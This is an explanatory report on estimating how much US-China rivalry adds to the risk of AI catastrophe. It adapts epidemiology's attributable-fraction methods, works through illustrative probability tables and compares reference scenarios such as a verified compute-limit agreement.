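# Estimating how much great-power rivalry contributes to the risk of AI catastrophe

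## What is being asked, and why turn to epidemiology?

The question is how much lower the probability of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) would be if the United States and China were not rivals. The two countries lead the world in AI, their governments compete over it openly, and many people believe the competition makes a disaster more likely. Greminger (2026), who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, warned in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* that an unrestrained AI race could have devastating and irreversible consequences. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts said the two countries risk driving humanity "off a cliff". Greminger did not quantify the danger, and few people who give such warnings do.

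An estimate of how much the rivalry contributes to the risk would help people decide where to spend money or effort. If the rivalry accounts for half of the risk, diplomacy between Washington and Beijing deserves much of the attention that now goes to technical research on safe AI. The case for diplomacy is weaker if the share is only a twentieth, unless diplomacy turns out to be unusually cheap or effective.

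The estimate could also be negative, meaning that rivalry reduces the risk. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, argued in November 2026 that American AI companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was talking about cyberattacks, not the end of humanity. But if his reasoning also holds for larger dangers, a world where American companies felt no pressure from China and slowed down could be more dangerous than the present one.

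### The main terms

From here on, "AI catastrophe" means an outcome in which advanced AI kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes control from it. A nuclear war over Taiwan in which AI played no part would not count, however many people it killed. The term overlaps with "existential risk", which philosophers use for the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. If an AI system killed a third of humanity and the survivors rebuilt, that would be an AI catastrophe but not an existential one. If a laboratory-made virus killed everybody without any help from AI, that would be an existential catastrophe only.

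Rivalry means strategic competition between the US and Chinese governments for power and security, whether or not it leads to war. One example is the American ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China. An AI race is a competition to build the most capable AI first, whether between states, between companies, or both. President Trump was referring to a race between states when he told reporters in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period" (quoted in Greminger).

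Much of the AI race is between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, compete for customers, investors and staff, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. Corporate competition here means the part of the AI race that would exist without rivalry between states. In practice, the two kinds of competition are hard to separate. A company that shortens its safety tests to release a model sooner may be worried about another American company, about China, or about both, and its managers may not know how much each worry influenced the decision.

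### Distal and proximal causes

Epidemiology is the study of how disease is distributed in populations and what causes it. Epidemiologists have long dealt with causes at different distances from the illness. In a death from tuberculosis, the proximal cause, the one close to the outcome, is infection with a bacterium. Poverty is a distal cause, a remote one that acts through other causes. Poor people more often live in crowded rooms, where the bacterium spreads easily, and more often eat badly, which weakens the body's defences. Crowding and malnutrition are mediators, the steps through which the distal cause acts.

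When a poor patient dies of tuberculosis, both the bacterium and the poverty caused the death. The bacterium is necessary for the disease, but the patient might well not have been infected if they hadn't been poor. A doctor has good reason to focus on the bacterium, and a housing minister on the crowding. Poverty also raises the risk of many other diseases, so it can matter more to a country's health than most of the causes recorded on death certificates, even though it is never recorded there itself.

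Something similar may hold for AI. Suppose a company releases a system that its staff cannot control, and the system causes a catastrophe. The release is the proximal cause, but rivalry could be a cause several steps earlier. Officials in Washington fear that China is about to pull ahead and press American companies to hurry. The company cuts its testing from six months to six weeks, and its staff miss a flaw that they would have found in the fourth month. A risk factor is anything that raises the probability of a bad outcome, whether or not it could cause that outcome alone. Rivalry can be a risk factor for AI catastrophe even though it cannot cause one alone, since somebody has to build the system.

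The parallel is limited because doctors have observed every link between poverty and tuberculosis many millions of times, while the chain from rivalry to catastrophe is a hypothesis. People can observe some of its early links, but nobody has seen the last one.

### Ord's estimate for great-power war

The philosopher Toby Ord brought this way of thinking to existential risk in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord had earlier worked on the ethics of global health, and he has credited the idea to the Global Burden of Disease project, a long-running international study of the amount and causes of death and illness worldwide. Researchers on that project count ill health in two ways. In the first, they sort it by disease, such as cancer or heart attacks. Each death goes under one heading, and the headings add up to the total. In the second, they estimate effects that cut across those headings,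 such as how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked, or how many years of healthy life people lose to alcohol. A smoker's death from lung cancer appears in both counts, under cancer in the first and under smoking in the second.

People who study existential risk had mostly kept to the first kind of count, with separate entries for asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Ord added the second. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he asked what would happen if one could press a button and make certain that the great powers would not go to war with each other over the coming century. His answer was that something like a tenth of all existential risk would go. He put the total at about one in six, so the calculation is:

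1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points.

On these figures, pressing the button would lower the total from about 16.7% to about 15%. Ord expected a drop of about this size because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He offered the figure of one-tenth as an informed guess and did not derive it from either reason.

Ord also claimed that such a figure can be compared with the figures for ordinary risks, because both measure how much the total risk would fall if the thing in question were removed. The table lists the numbers he gave Wiblin and colleagues, all for the coming century.

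| Source of risk | How it acts | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI | directly | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | directly | about 3.3% (1 in 30) |
| Great-power war | as a risk factor | about 1.7% (1 in 60) |
| Climate change | as a risk factor | between 0.1% and 1% |
| Climate change | directly | about 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| All natural risks together | directly | not much above 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

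The estimated risk from great-power war is more than a hundred times that from all natural risks combined. Yet people who worry about existential risk, Ord said, tend to see someone who works on asteroids as a colleague and someone who tries to defuse tensions between China and America as an outsider, even though the second person may be working on a much larger share of the risk.

Ord was also wary of his own idea, because almost everything that people already value has some bearing on humanity's prospects. Better education, for example, might be what he called a security factor, the opposite of a risk factor. Someone who already wanted to work on education could use the concept to justify doing so, which would take effort away from specific dangers that hardly anyone works on. He also showed in the interview that multiplying small numbers often gives disappointing results. If there is a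 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change, and it would make extinction from a natural pandemic ten times as likely, the added risk is less than 0.005 percentage points, since Ord puts the pandemic risk at about 1 in 10,000. If the strain of climate change on governments instead raised the risk from AI by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, the increase would be about two hundred times as large.

A risk factor's importance therefore comes mostly from the largest risks it affects. AI is by far the largest risk on Ord's list, which is a good reason to ask about rivalry and AI in particular. Even a modest proportional effect on AI risk would outweigh large effects on most other risks.

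### Why the tenth does not carry over

Ord's figure of one tenth concerns war and all existential risks, while the question here concerns rivalry and AI. Neither difference is small, so we can't answer the question by taking one tenth of a 10% AI risk to get one percentage point.

If we treat Ord's total as a simple sum, which is roughly right for this purpose, AI supplies 10 of the 16.7 percentage points and everything else supplies 6.7. Preventing great-power war removes 1.7 points, but Ord did not say which risks they come from. His estimate is therefore compatible with war accounting for anything from none of the AI risk, if those points all come from nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, to a sixth of it, if they all come from AI. This assumes that war does not make any of the risks smaller.

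The step from war to rivalry is harder to bound. Ord's examples of great-power war were the two World Wars and, "perhaps as a cold example", the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, so if the Cold War counts, Ord's button would remove much of what this report calls rivalry, including arms races and mutual suspicion. If it does not count, the button would leave all of that in place, and two governments could keep pushing each other towards unsafe AI for decades without going to war. Removing rivalry could then lower the risk by much more than removing war would. But Ord had every great power in mind, and the United States and China are only one pair, so removing rivalry between them alone could have a smaller effect.

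### The two governments in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments are competing over AI while negotiating about it. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI and a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The last official talks were in May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). On November 16 the US government restricted China's use of advanced American chips through data centres in other countries (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Three days later Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), while Trump warned that regulation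 could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne reported that Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that competition between the countries would not affect this. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Rivalry has eased in some respects and hardened in others within a single week, so it can't be treated as simply present or absent. Anyone who refers to a world without rivalry has to specify what that world would be like.

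### What stands in the way

Epidemiologists have a standard measure for the kind of quantity Ord sought, called the attributable fraction. It is the proportion of a risk that would disappear if a given cause were replaced by a stated alternative. Whether it can be used for rivalry and AI depends on how well it handles three difficulties.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the shares of risk attributed to different factors do not have to add up to one, because removing one factor also removes part of the effect of another. Great-power rivalry and corporate competition probably overlap in this way. Suppose a company causes a disaster by releasing an unsafe system that it would have held back if either pressure had been absent. Removing either one would have prevented the disaster, so an analyst who attributes the full risk to each and adds the two counts it twice.

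The effect of a cause also depends on other conditions, such as how difficult it is to build safe AI. If it is easy, a hurried company will probably build it safely anyway, and rivalry will have done little harm. If it is so difficult that ten more years of work would not be enough, hurrying also makes little difference. Rivalry would matter most in between, where a few extra months or years of care decide the outcome. Researchers disagree strongly about how difficult the problem is, so two of them could accept the same account of US-China relations and still attribute very different shares of the risk to rivalry.

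Finally, the data needed for such an estimate are missing. Epidemiologists worked out how many deaths smoking causes by following large numbers of smokers and non-smokers and comparing their death rates. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no cases to count. We can also observe only one world, in which the United States and China are rivals, so we have no world without the rivalry to compare it with.

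## How does epidemiology calculate the share of a disease due to one cause?

To find the share of a disease that is due to one cause, epidemiologists compare the number of cases that occurred with the number that would have occurred without the cause. Mansournia and Altman (2018), in *Population attributable fraction*, write the attributable fraction as

(O − E) / O

where O is the observed number of cases and E is the number expected with no exposure. "Exposure" is the epidemiologist's word for contact with a suspected cause, such as tobacco smoke.

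Their example comes from Richard Doll, the British epidemiologist who helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer. Around 1950 Doll worked with a figure of 11,189 lung cancer deaths in England and Wales. He estimated that 1,875 of them would have happened even if nobody had smoked. The other 9,314 were due to smoking:

(11,189 − 1,875) / 11,189 = 83%

The 11,189 is a count of actual deaths, while the 1,875 is an estimate of how many there would have been in an England without smokers. Doll inferred it from a study he did with Austin Bradford Hill, which compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of other people. Every attributable fraction requires a similar estimate of how much disease there would be without the cause.

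### Levin's formula

Researchers often lack such counts but know how common an exposure is and how much it raises the risk. Morton Levin introduced a formula for this situation in 1953, according to Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the proportion of the population that is exposed, and RR is the relative risk, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people.

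The formula follows from a short calculation. Let r0 be the risk among unexposed people. Exposed people then have a risk of RR × r0, and the average over the whole population is

r = p × RR × r0 + (1 − p) × r0 = r0 × (1 + p(RR − 1))

If the exposure disappeared, everyone's risk would be r0, so the excess is r − r0, which equals r0 × p(RR − 1). Dividing the excess by r cancels r0 and gives Levin's formula.

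Suppose half of a population smokes and smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by ten. The fraction of cases due to smoking is then 4.5/5.5, or 82%. If only one person in a hundred smoked, it would be 8%, although smoking would be just as dangerous to each smoker. Vivarium Research's *Population Attributable Fractions*, a guide for people who simulate disease, gives the example of X-rays during pregnancy, which are strongly associated with childhood leukaemia but so rare that they may account for only a small share of cases.

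The fraction also depends on how broadly one defines the exposure. Levine (2007) pointed out in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that treating being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer could give an attributable fraction of 100% without revealing anything about what causes the disease. Defining rivalry to include every disagreement between Washington and Beijing could inflate its share in the same way.

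### From patients to possible futures

An AI catastrophe would happen at most once, so Levine's version of the attributable fraction, which uses only probabilities, is more useful here than a count of cases. It subtracts the probability of the disease among the unexposed from the overall probability, then divides the result by the overall probability.

We can apply Levin's formula to a single event by replacing the population of people with a population of possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Rivalry continues in some futures and ends in others, much as some people smoke and others don't. A future with an AI catastrophe corresponds to a patient with the disease, and Levin's p becomes the probability that rivalry continues.

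Climate scientists have already adapted the attributable fraction from epidemiology, as *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) describes. Researchers run a climate model many times under real-world conditions, and many times with one influence removed, such as greenhouse gas emissions. They then compare how often a certain kind of extreme weather occurs in the two sets of runs. The European summer of 2003, with its famous heat wave, happened only once, but researchers can simulate thousands of summers to estimate how often such heat occurs. One such study concluded that human influence very likely accounts for more than half of the risk of European summers hotter than a certain threshold.

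The precedent shows that the arithmetic makes sense for events that happen once. However, forecasters have to weight futures with and without rivalry largely by judgement, without the physics that climate models rest on, and two forecasters can reasonably choose different weights.

The calculation uses three probabilities. P1 is the probability of AI catastrophe if rivalry continues. P0 is its probability in a reference scenario, a specific alternative world without the rivalry. P is the overall probability, which accounts for uncertainty about whether rivalry will continue. Suppose, for illustration, that P1 is 10%, P0 is 7%, and the world will look like the reference scenario if rivalry ends.

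| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 10 / 7 | 1.43 |
| Difference in risk | 10 − 7 | 3 percentage points |
| Attributable fraction if rivalry is certain to continue | (10 − 7) / 10 | 30% |
| P if rivalry has an 80% chance of continuing | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 | 9.4% |
| Attributable fraction in that case | (9.4 − 7) / 9.4 | about 26% |

Levin's formula also gives 26%, with p = 0.8 and RR = 1.43. The fraction is below 30% because one in five futures has no rivalry to remove. Two analysts who report 30% and 26% may therefore agree about how dangerous the rivalry is and disagree only about how long it will last.

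The fraction does not measure the size of the total risk. If P1 were 1% and P0 were 0.7%, rivalry would still account for 30% of the risk, but ending it would lower the risk by only 0.3 percentage points. Anyone choosing between diplomacy and another way of reducing risk needs to know the difference in percentage points as well as the fraction.

If rivalry made the world safer, so that P1 was 10% and P0 was 12%, the fraction would be (10 − 12)/10, or −20%.

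### When the formula gives the right answer

The association between the exposure and the outcome has to be causal. Hannart and colleagues use the example of a barometer, whose needle falls before it rains. Holding the needle still would not stop the rain. Similarly, catastrophe could be more common in futures with rivalry even if rivalry did not cause it.

This can happen through confounding, where a third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome. The pace of AI progress might be such a factor. Fast progress gives governments more reason to treat AI as a strategic prize, so rivalry is more likely to continue. It could also be dangerous in itself, because researchers have less time to make each system safe. Here is an invented example in which fast and slow progress are equally likely, and rivalry multiplies the risk by 1.43 in both cases.

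| Progress | Rivalry | Share of futures | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if rivalry were removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | continues | 45% | 15% | 10.5% |
| Fast | ends | 5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Slow | continues | 35% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Slow | ends | 15% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The average risk across all these futures is 9.55%. Removing the rivalry without changing the pace of progress would lower it to 7%. The correct attributable fraction is therefore (9.55 − 7)/9.55, or about 27%.

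Much of the apparent effect of rivalry is due to fast progress, which is more common in the futures where rivalry continues. Without adjusting for the speed of progress, the average risk is 10.6% in the futures with rivalry and 5.25% in those without it, which gives a relative risk of 2.02 and an attributable fraction of 45%.

Epidemiologists deal with this by adjusting the relative risk, which means comparing exposed and unexposed people who are alike in other respects. In the table, comparing fast futures with fast ones and slow futures with slow ones gives an adjusted relative risk of 1.43. Many then mistakenly put the adjusted figure into Levin's formula. With p = 0.8, this gives 25.5%, but the correct figure is 26.7%.

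In *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*, Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) explain why the two do not match. Levin's formula applies the increase in risk to an average baseline, which is 7% here. But the futures with rivalry more often have fast progress, so their risk would have been 7.4% even without rivalry. Applying the 43% increase to 7% therefore understates the risk that rivalry adds. In the paper's example, about high blood pressure and physical activity, Levin's formula gives 18.4%, while the true fraction is 20%.

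A formula by the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen avoids this problem by multiplying the proportion of *cases* that had the exposure by (1 − 1/RR). In the example, 89% of the catastrophes occur in futures with rivalry, and 89% × 30% gives the correct 26.7%. Ferguson and colleagues note that the Global Burden of Disease project, which gave Ord his idea, still uses Levin's formula because published exposure figures are easier to find for whole populations than for patients.

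The error is usually modest, at 10% to 20% of the fraction in most realistic cases, according to Vivarium Research's account of simulations by Darrow and Steenland. A true 50% might therefore come out as 40%. The formula understates the fraction if the third factor makes both the exposure and the disease more likely, and overstates it if the factor makes one more likely and the other less likely. For rivalry and AI, this error matters much less than ignoring the confounding altogether, which turned 27% into 45% in the example. A forecaster can avoid the formula's error by estimating P and P0 directly. It is more likely to affect someone who combines one expert's relative risk with another's estimate of the chance that rivalry continues.

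Finally, removing the exposure can change other risk factors. Mansournia and Altman note that the usual calculation assumes these stay the same, which may be false even for smoking. People who quit smoking may also drink less, and then it is unclear which change prevented a heart attack.

Rivalry between two governments affects far more than a smoking habit does. If the rivalry ended, the United States might lift its ban on selling advanced chips to China. Chinese companies could then build larger AI systems, and competition between companies might become fiercer. But the two governments might also agree on safety rules that companies in both countries had to follow. P0 has to be the risk after all such reactions, because a world identical to today's except for the hostility could not exist. The reactions would depend on how the rivalry ended, so the reference scenario has to specify that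 too.

### Excess cases and etiologic cases

Even a correct calculation can be misunderstood, because "attributable" has two meanings. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) distinguishes excess cases from etiologic cases. An excess case would not have occurred during the study period without the exposure. In an etiologic case, the exposure played some part in causing the disease. Every excess case is also etiologic, but an etiologic case is not an excess case if the exposure only brought forward an illness that the person would have developed before the end of the study anyway.

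Greenland and Robins imagine a group of military personnel exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia. Without the radiation, there would have been 18 cases. The excess is six cases, so the excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%.

The number of these 24 people harmed by the radiation depends on how it caused harm. If it caused mutations in six people and had no effect on anyone else, it harmed six, and the etiologic fraction is also 25%. But it may instead have made every leukaemia appear five years early. Without the radiation, the six people who fell ill in the last five years would then still have been healthy when the study ended, and the other 18 would have fallen ill later, but still within the 20 years. In that case the radiation harmed all 24, and the etiologic fraction is 100%.

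The study would produce the same counts under either account, so a larger study would not help researchers choose between them. They would need to know how radiation produces leukaemia. Without that knowledge, they can still estimate the excess fraction, and Doll's 83% and the 30% in the rivalry example are both excess fractions. Columbia Public Health warns that researchers often want to interpret their result as an etiologic fraction when they have calculated an excess fraction, which is only a lower limit for the etiologic fraction.

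The etiologic fraction can be 100% even when the excess fraction is zero. Greenland and Robins give the example of Americans born in 1860 who caught rabies. The disease killed everyone who developed symptoms, so the etiologic fraction for death is 100%. But all of them would have died within 120 years of infection even without rabies, so the excess fraction over that period is zero.

Time matters for AI in the same way. Suppose rivalry leads to a catastrophe in 2040, and competition between companies would otherwise have led to one in 2070. This is an excess case in a forecast that runs to 2050, because without rivalry there would have been no catastrophe by then. It is not an excess case in a forecast that runs to 2100, so the attributable fraction leaves it out, even though rivalry brought the catastrophe forward by 30 years. An attributable fraction for AI catastrophe therefore means little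 unless its author states the period. When the timing of a harm is important, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the time lost directly, for example in years of life.

### If a catastrophe happened, would rivalry have been necessary for it?

Imagine that rivalry has continued and a catastrophe has happened. The probability that it would not have happened without the rivalry is what Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the probability of necessity, or PN. It is natural to assume that PN equals the attributable fraction of 30%. Tian and Pearl proved that, without confounding, the two risks only place PN within a range:

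max(0, 1 − P0/P1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − P0)/P1)

With P1 at 10% and P0 at 7%, the lower limit is 1 − 0.07/0.10, or 30%. The upper limit works out to 0.93/0.10, or 9.3, so it is capped at 100%. The upper limit falls below 100% only when P1 and P0 add up to more than 100%, so it excludes nothing when both risks are small.

To see why the range is so wide, imagine 100 futures with rivalry, ten of which end in catastrophe. Without rivalry, seven of the same 100 futures end in catastrophe. If those seven are all among the original ten, removing rivalry prevents three of the ten catastrophes, and PN is 30%. But if all seven are futures that were safe with rivalry, removing it prevents all ten catastrophes but causes seven others, and PN is 100%. P1 and P0 are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone which case is true.

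PN equals the lower limit if the cause never prevents the outcome. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity. It is plausible for smoking and lung cancer, since it's hard to think of anyone whom cigarettes protected from the disease, but less plausible for rivalry. Fear of Chinese spies might lead an American company to guard a dangerous AI system so well that terrorists can't steal it either. Without rivalry, the company might be careless and the terrorists might succeed. If rivalry prevented just one catastrophe this way in the 100 futures, only six of the seven catastrophes without rivalry would be among the original ten. Removing rivalry would then have prevented four of the ten, and PN would be 40%.

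Rivalry could reduce the overall risk and still cause the catastrophe that occurs. If P0 were 12%, the attributable fraction would be −20%, but PN could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

When monotonicity holds, the attributable fraction equals PN multiplied by the proportion of cases that had the exposure, as Webster shows in *Relative risks, the probability of necessity, and attributable fractions*. In the unconfounded example with an 80% chance of continued rivalry, 85% of catastrophes occur in futures with rivalry, and multiplying this by the PN of 30% gives the 26% found earlier.

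Tian and Pearl report that in lawsuits over harmful products, courts have often held a defendant responsible if the relative risk was above 2. PN must then be more than 50%, so the product more likely than not caused the harm. The rule is cautious because PN can be larger than the attributable fraction, and so may be above 50% even when the relative risk is far below 2. Rivalry, with its relative risk of 1.43, would fall below the rule's threshold even if it had been necessary for every catastrophe.

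Tian and Pearl also invented a case about a drug in which the usual calculation goes wrong. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients who receive the drug die, against 14 of every 1,000 who don't. The excess is 2 of the 16 deaths, which suggests a 12.5% chance that the drug caused any given death among patients who received it. Outside the experiment, patients choose for themselves and half of them take the drug. Of every 1,000 users, 2 die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users. The experiment implies that 28 of every 2,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. The 1,000 non-users already account for all 28 of those deaths, so no user would have died without the drug. The drug therefore killed both users who died, and PN is 100%. The experiment alone was misleading because, outside it, the patients who were going to die anyway had avoided the drug.

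If 30% of the risk is attributable to rivalry, rivalry may therefore still play a part in the other 70%. Levine writes that in breast cancer research, people wrongly took an attributable fraction of about 25% for the known risk factors to mean that 75% of the disease was unexplained. Rivalry could be necessary for more than 30% of the catastrophes if it also prevents some. It could also contribute to catastrophes that would have happened without it, for instance by making a company release a flawed system in March that commercial pressure would have made it release in September.

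Much of this uncertainty doesn't matter to a government deciding whether to try to end the rivalry. Removing the rivalry from the 100 futures lowers the number of catastrophes from ten to seven, whether it prevents three catastrophes or prevents all ten and causes seven in other futures. Someone asking after a catastrophe whether the rivalry was to blame would need PN, which can't be determined from P1 and P0 alone.

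## What exactly would be removed if the rivalry were removed?

The attributable fraction is undefined until someone describes the world without the rivalry. That could be a world in which Washington and Beijing have signed a treaty limiting AI, or one in which an economic collapse has left China unable to build advanced systems. The risk of catastrophe might be very different in those two worlds, and P0 can represent only one of them at a time.

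### Does obesity shorten life?

Epidemiologists have argued over a similar problem. Many studies estimate how many deaths obesity causes by comparing the death rates of people with different body mass indexes (BMIs). Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman of Harvard objected that such studies do not specify how an obese person would have reached a lower BMI. Two ways of reaching the same BMI could have different effects on how long that person lives.

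Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) illustrate the objection with hypothetical numbers in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*. Exercise might prevent 100,000 deaths a year among obese people, dieting 50,000, both together 120,000, and liposuction none. On Hernán and Taubman's view, it then makes no sense to ask how many deaths obesity causes, and researchers should instead ask about a well-defined intervention, meaning a change specified precisely enough to have one predictable effect.

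Vandenbroucke and his co-authors reject this conclusion. They point out that "exercise" is vague too, since running and boxing may affect mortality differently. Sprinting 100 metres and sprinting 200 may also differ, so nobody could ever finish specifying the exercise. In other cases the method hardly matters. Several kinds of drugs lower blood pressure in different ways, and patients generally benefit whichever one they take.

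Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, separates the effect of a condition from the effects of the methods people use to change it. Researchers can define the effect of obesity by imagining that nature changes only the fat in a person's body and every organ then responds as it normally would. He compares this with smoking. A government can ban cigarette advertising but cannot simply stop people from smoking. Researchers still want to know what smoking itself does, because knowing this helps them judge any policy against it.

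We can imagine the same operation on rivalry, removing it while leaving its causes, such as the dispute over Taiwan and China's economic growth, as they are. Companies and governments would then react. This is a meaningful question, but it gives a forecaster little help, because rivalry includes bans on chip sales, military AI programmes, secrecy and the fear of falling behind, and the forecaster still has to decide which of these disappear. Pearl accepts that a full description of obesity would also need many factors besides BMI.

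The blood-pressure example suggests a practical test, which is to estimate P0 for several ways of ending the rivalry. If the estimates are close together, the exact wording doesn't matter much, but if they are far apart, a forecaster shouldn't report any single number as the share of the risk due to rivalry.

### How the Global Burden of Disease project chooses

The Global Burden of Disease project needed one rule for comparing the 79 risks in its 2015 edition. According to Forouzanfar, Afshin and colleagues (2016), in *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, the project compares actual exposure with the theoretical minimum risk exposure level. This is the level at which the population's risk is lowest, whether or not any country could reach it. The level is zero for industrial trans fats, according to *The burden of dietary risk factors in the Nordic and Baltic countries*.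 It is a range for BMI, because being very thin is also dangerous. The project widened that range from 21–23 to 20–25 in 2015, according to *The burden of non-communicable diseases attributable to high BMI in Brazil, 1990–2017*.

Such choices can greatly change the result. In *Burden of disease attributable to PM2.5 at low exposure levels*, Lehtomäki, Aasvang and colleagues (2025) estimated that fine particles in the air caused 1,448 deaths in Norway in 2016, compared with perfectly clean air. When they counted only the harm from concentrations above 6 micrograms per cubic metre, the estimate fell by 91%, because the average Norwegian breathed air with about 5 micrograms. In a hypothetical Norway with an average of 30 micrograms, the same change lowered the estimate by only 17%. The reference level matters most when actual conditions are already close to it. If a forecaster thinks US-China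 relations are only slightly worse than in the reference scenario, a small change to that scenario could likewise remove most of the estimated effect of rivalry.

The project's rule is hard to apply to rivalry because, as with BMI, the safest level may not be zero if some competition makes governments guard dangerous systems more carefully. The rule also produces the largest possible fraction, because it always picks the safest alternative. That is fair if every risk is treated the same way, but an analyst who compared rivalry with the safest world imaginable, and corporate competition with a slightly calmer market, would exaggerate rivalry's contribution.

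Epidemiologists sometimes use less demanding reference levels. *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* defines a plausible level as one that is imaginable, even if it is unlikely to be reached soon, and a feasible level as one that some population has already reached. A fourth kind accounts for the cost of reducing the exposure. For diarrhoea, the study used a plausible level, at which everyone boils and filters their drinking water and washes their hands with soap.

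Forouzanfar and colleagues also distinguish attributable burden from avoidable burden. Attributable burden is the disease that would not exist today if past exposure had been different, and avoidable burden is the future disease that a change made now could prevent. Most people who ask about rivalry and AI want to know about avoidable risk, although the formula has the same form in both cases.

### Four reference scenarios

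The table describes four worlds people might have in mind when they talk about removing the rivalry. The probabilities are invented, with the overall risk of AI catastrophe, P, set at 20%.

| Reference scenario | What changes | What stays the same | P0 | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verified US-China agreement limiting advanced AI | Both countries stop training more powerful systems | Distrust, armed forces, the dispute over Taiwan | 12% | (20 − 12) / 20 = 40% |
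| Better relations without an AI agreement | Less hostility, more trade and official contact | No limits on AI; companies compete as before | 18% | (20 − 18) / 20 = 10% |
| A China unable to compete | The United States has no close foreign competitor | Hostility; competition between American companies | 15% | (20 − 15) / 20 = 25% |
| The rivalry never arose | Decades of history | How hard it is to make AI safe; the money to be made from AI | none given | none given |

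Three analysts could therefore agree completely about the present danger and report that rivalry accounts for 40%, 10% or 25% of it.

The most detailed proposal for a verified agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training methods. People could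 still use existing AI models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

The proposal assumes that the two governments still distrust each other, and it supports each country's independent efforts to check on the other. Much of the rivalry would therefore remain, but the AI race would stop. It would also stop between companies, since an American developer could no longer train a larger model to beat another American developer. The 40% in the table therefore includes harm from corporate competition, so not all of it is due to rivalry between the two countries.

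P0 under an agreement would also depend on who joined and how long it lasted. Scher and his co-authors expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would catch up, probably within a couple of years. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader objected that researchers might meanwhile discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which data-centre inspectors would not notice. The forecast period also matters, since a forecast to 2035 would count the whole delay as risk removed and one to 2100 would not.

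Better relations without an AI agreement might involve lower tariffs, regular summits and an end to the chip bans. Relations like these have existed before, so they are feasible in the epidemiologists' sense. American companies would have less reason to fear China but as much reason as before to fear each other, and Chinese companies could buy better chips. The invented P0 of 18% reflects a guess that these changes would help only a little.

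China might become unable to compete because of an economic crisis, or because American export controls worked perfectly. The cause would matter, because a China that fell behind through its own economic mistakes might feel less threatened than one that the United States had deliberately held back. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that China has reason to act early because it is behind. Its leaders may fear an American cyberattack that they could not resist, and might take control of shipping around Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. A forecaster therefore has to say whether the 15% describes only the risk once China has dropped out or also includes the dangers along the way.

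A world in which the rivalry never arose is not a meaningless scenario just because no government could bring it about. *Authors' Reply to* (Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce, 2016) summarises a dispute in which the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and his co-authors maintained that an intervention has to be well defined but need not be feasible. We can ask how many people would be alive if an earthquake had not happened, even though nobody can prevent one.

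A world in which the rivalry never arose is hard to describe. Vandenbroucke and colleagues quote VanderWeele's remark that it is easier to imagine a patient taking a different pill, with everything else the same, than to imagine that yesterday was ten degrees cooler. A cooler day would have required different winds and air pressure. The rivalry might never have arisen because China became a democracy in 1989, because it stayed poor, or because the United States accepted it as an equal. Each history would have produced a different AI industry, so the table gives no P0. This scenario would also be more useful to a historian than to a diplomat.

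### War, the AI race and talk of a race

Ending the AI race would not prevent a war. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the two countries could still fight over Taiwan with the AI systems they already had. Preventing a war would not end the rivalry either. Better relations would make war less likely, but the AI race could speed up.

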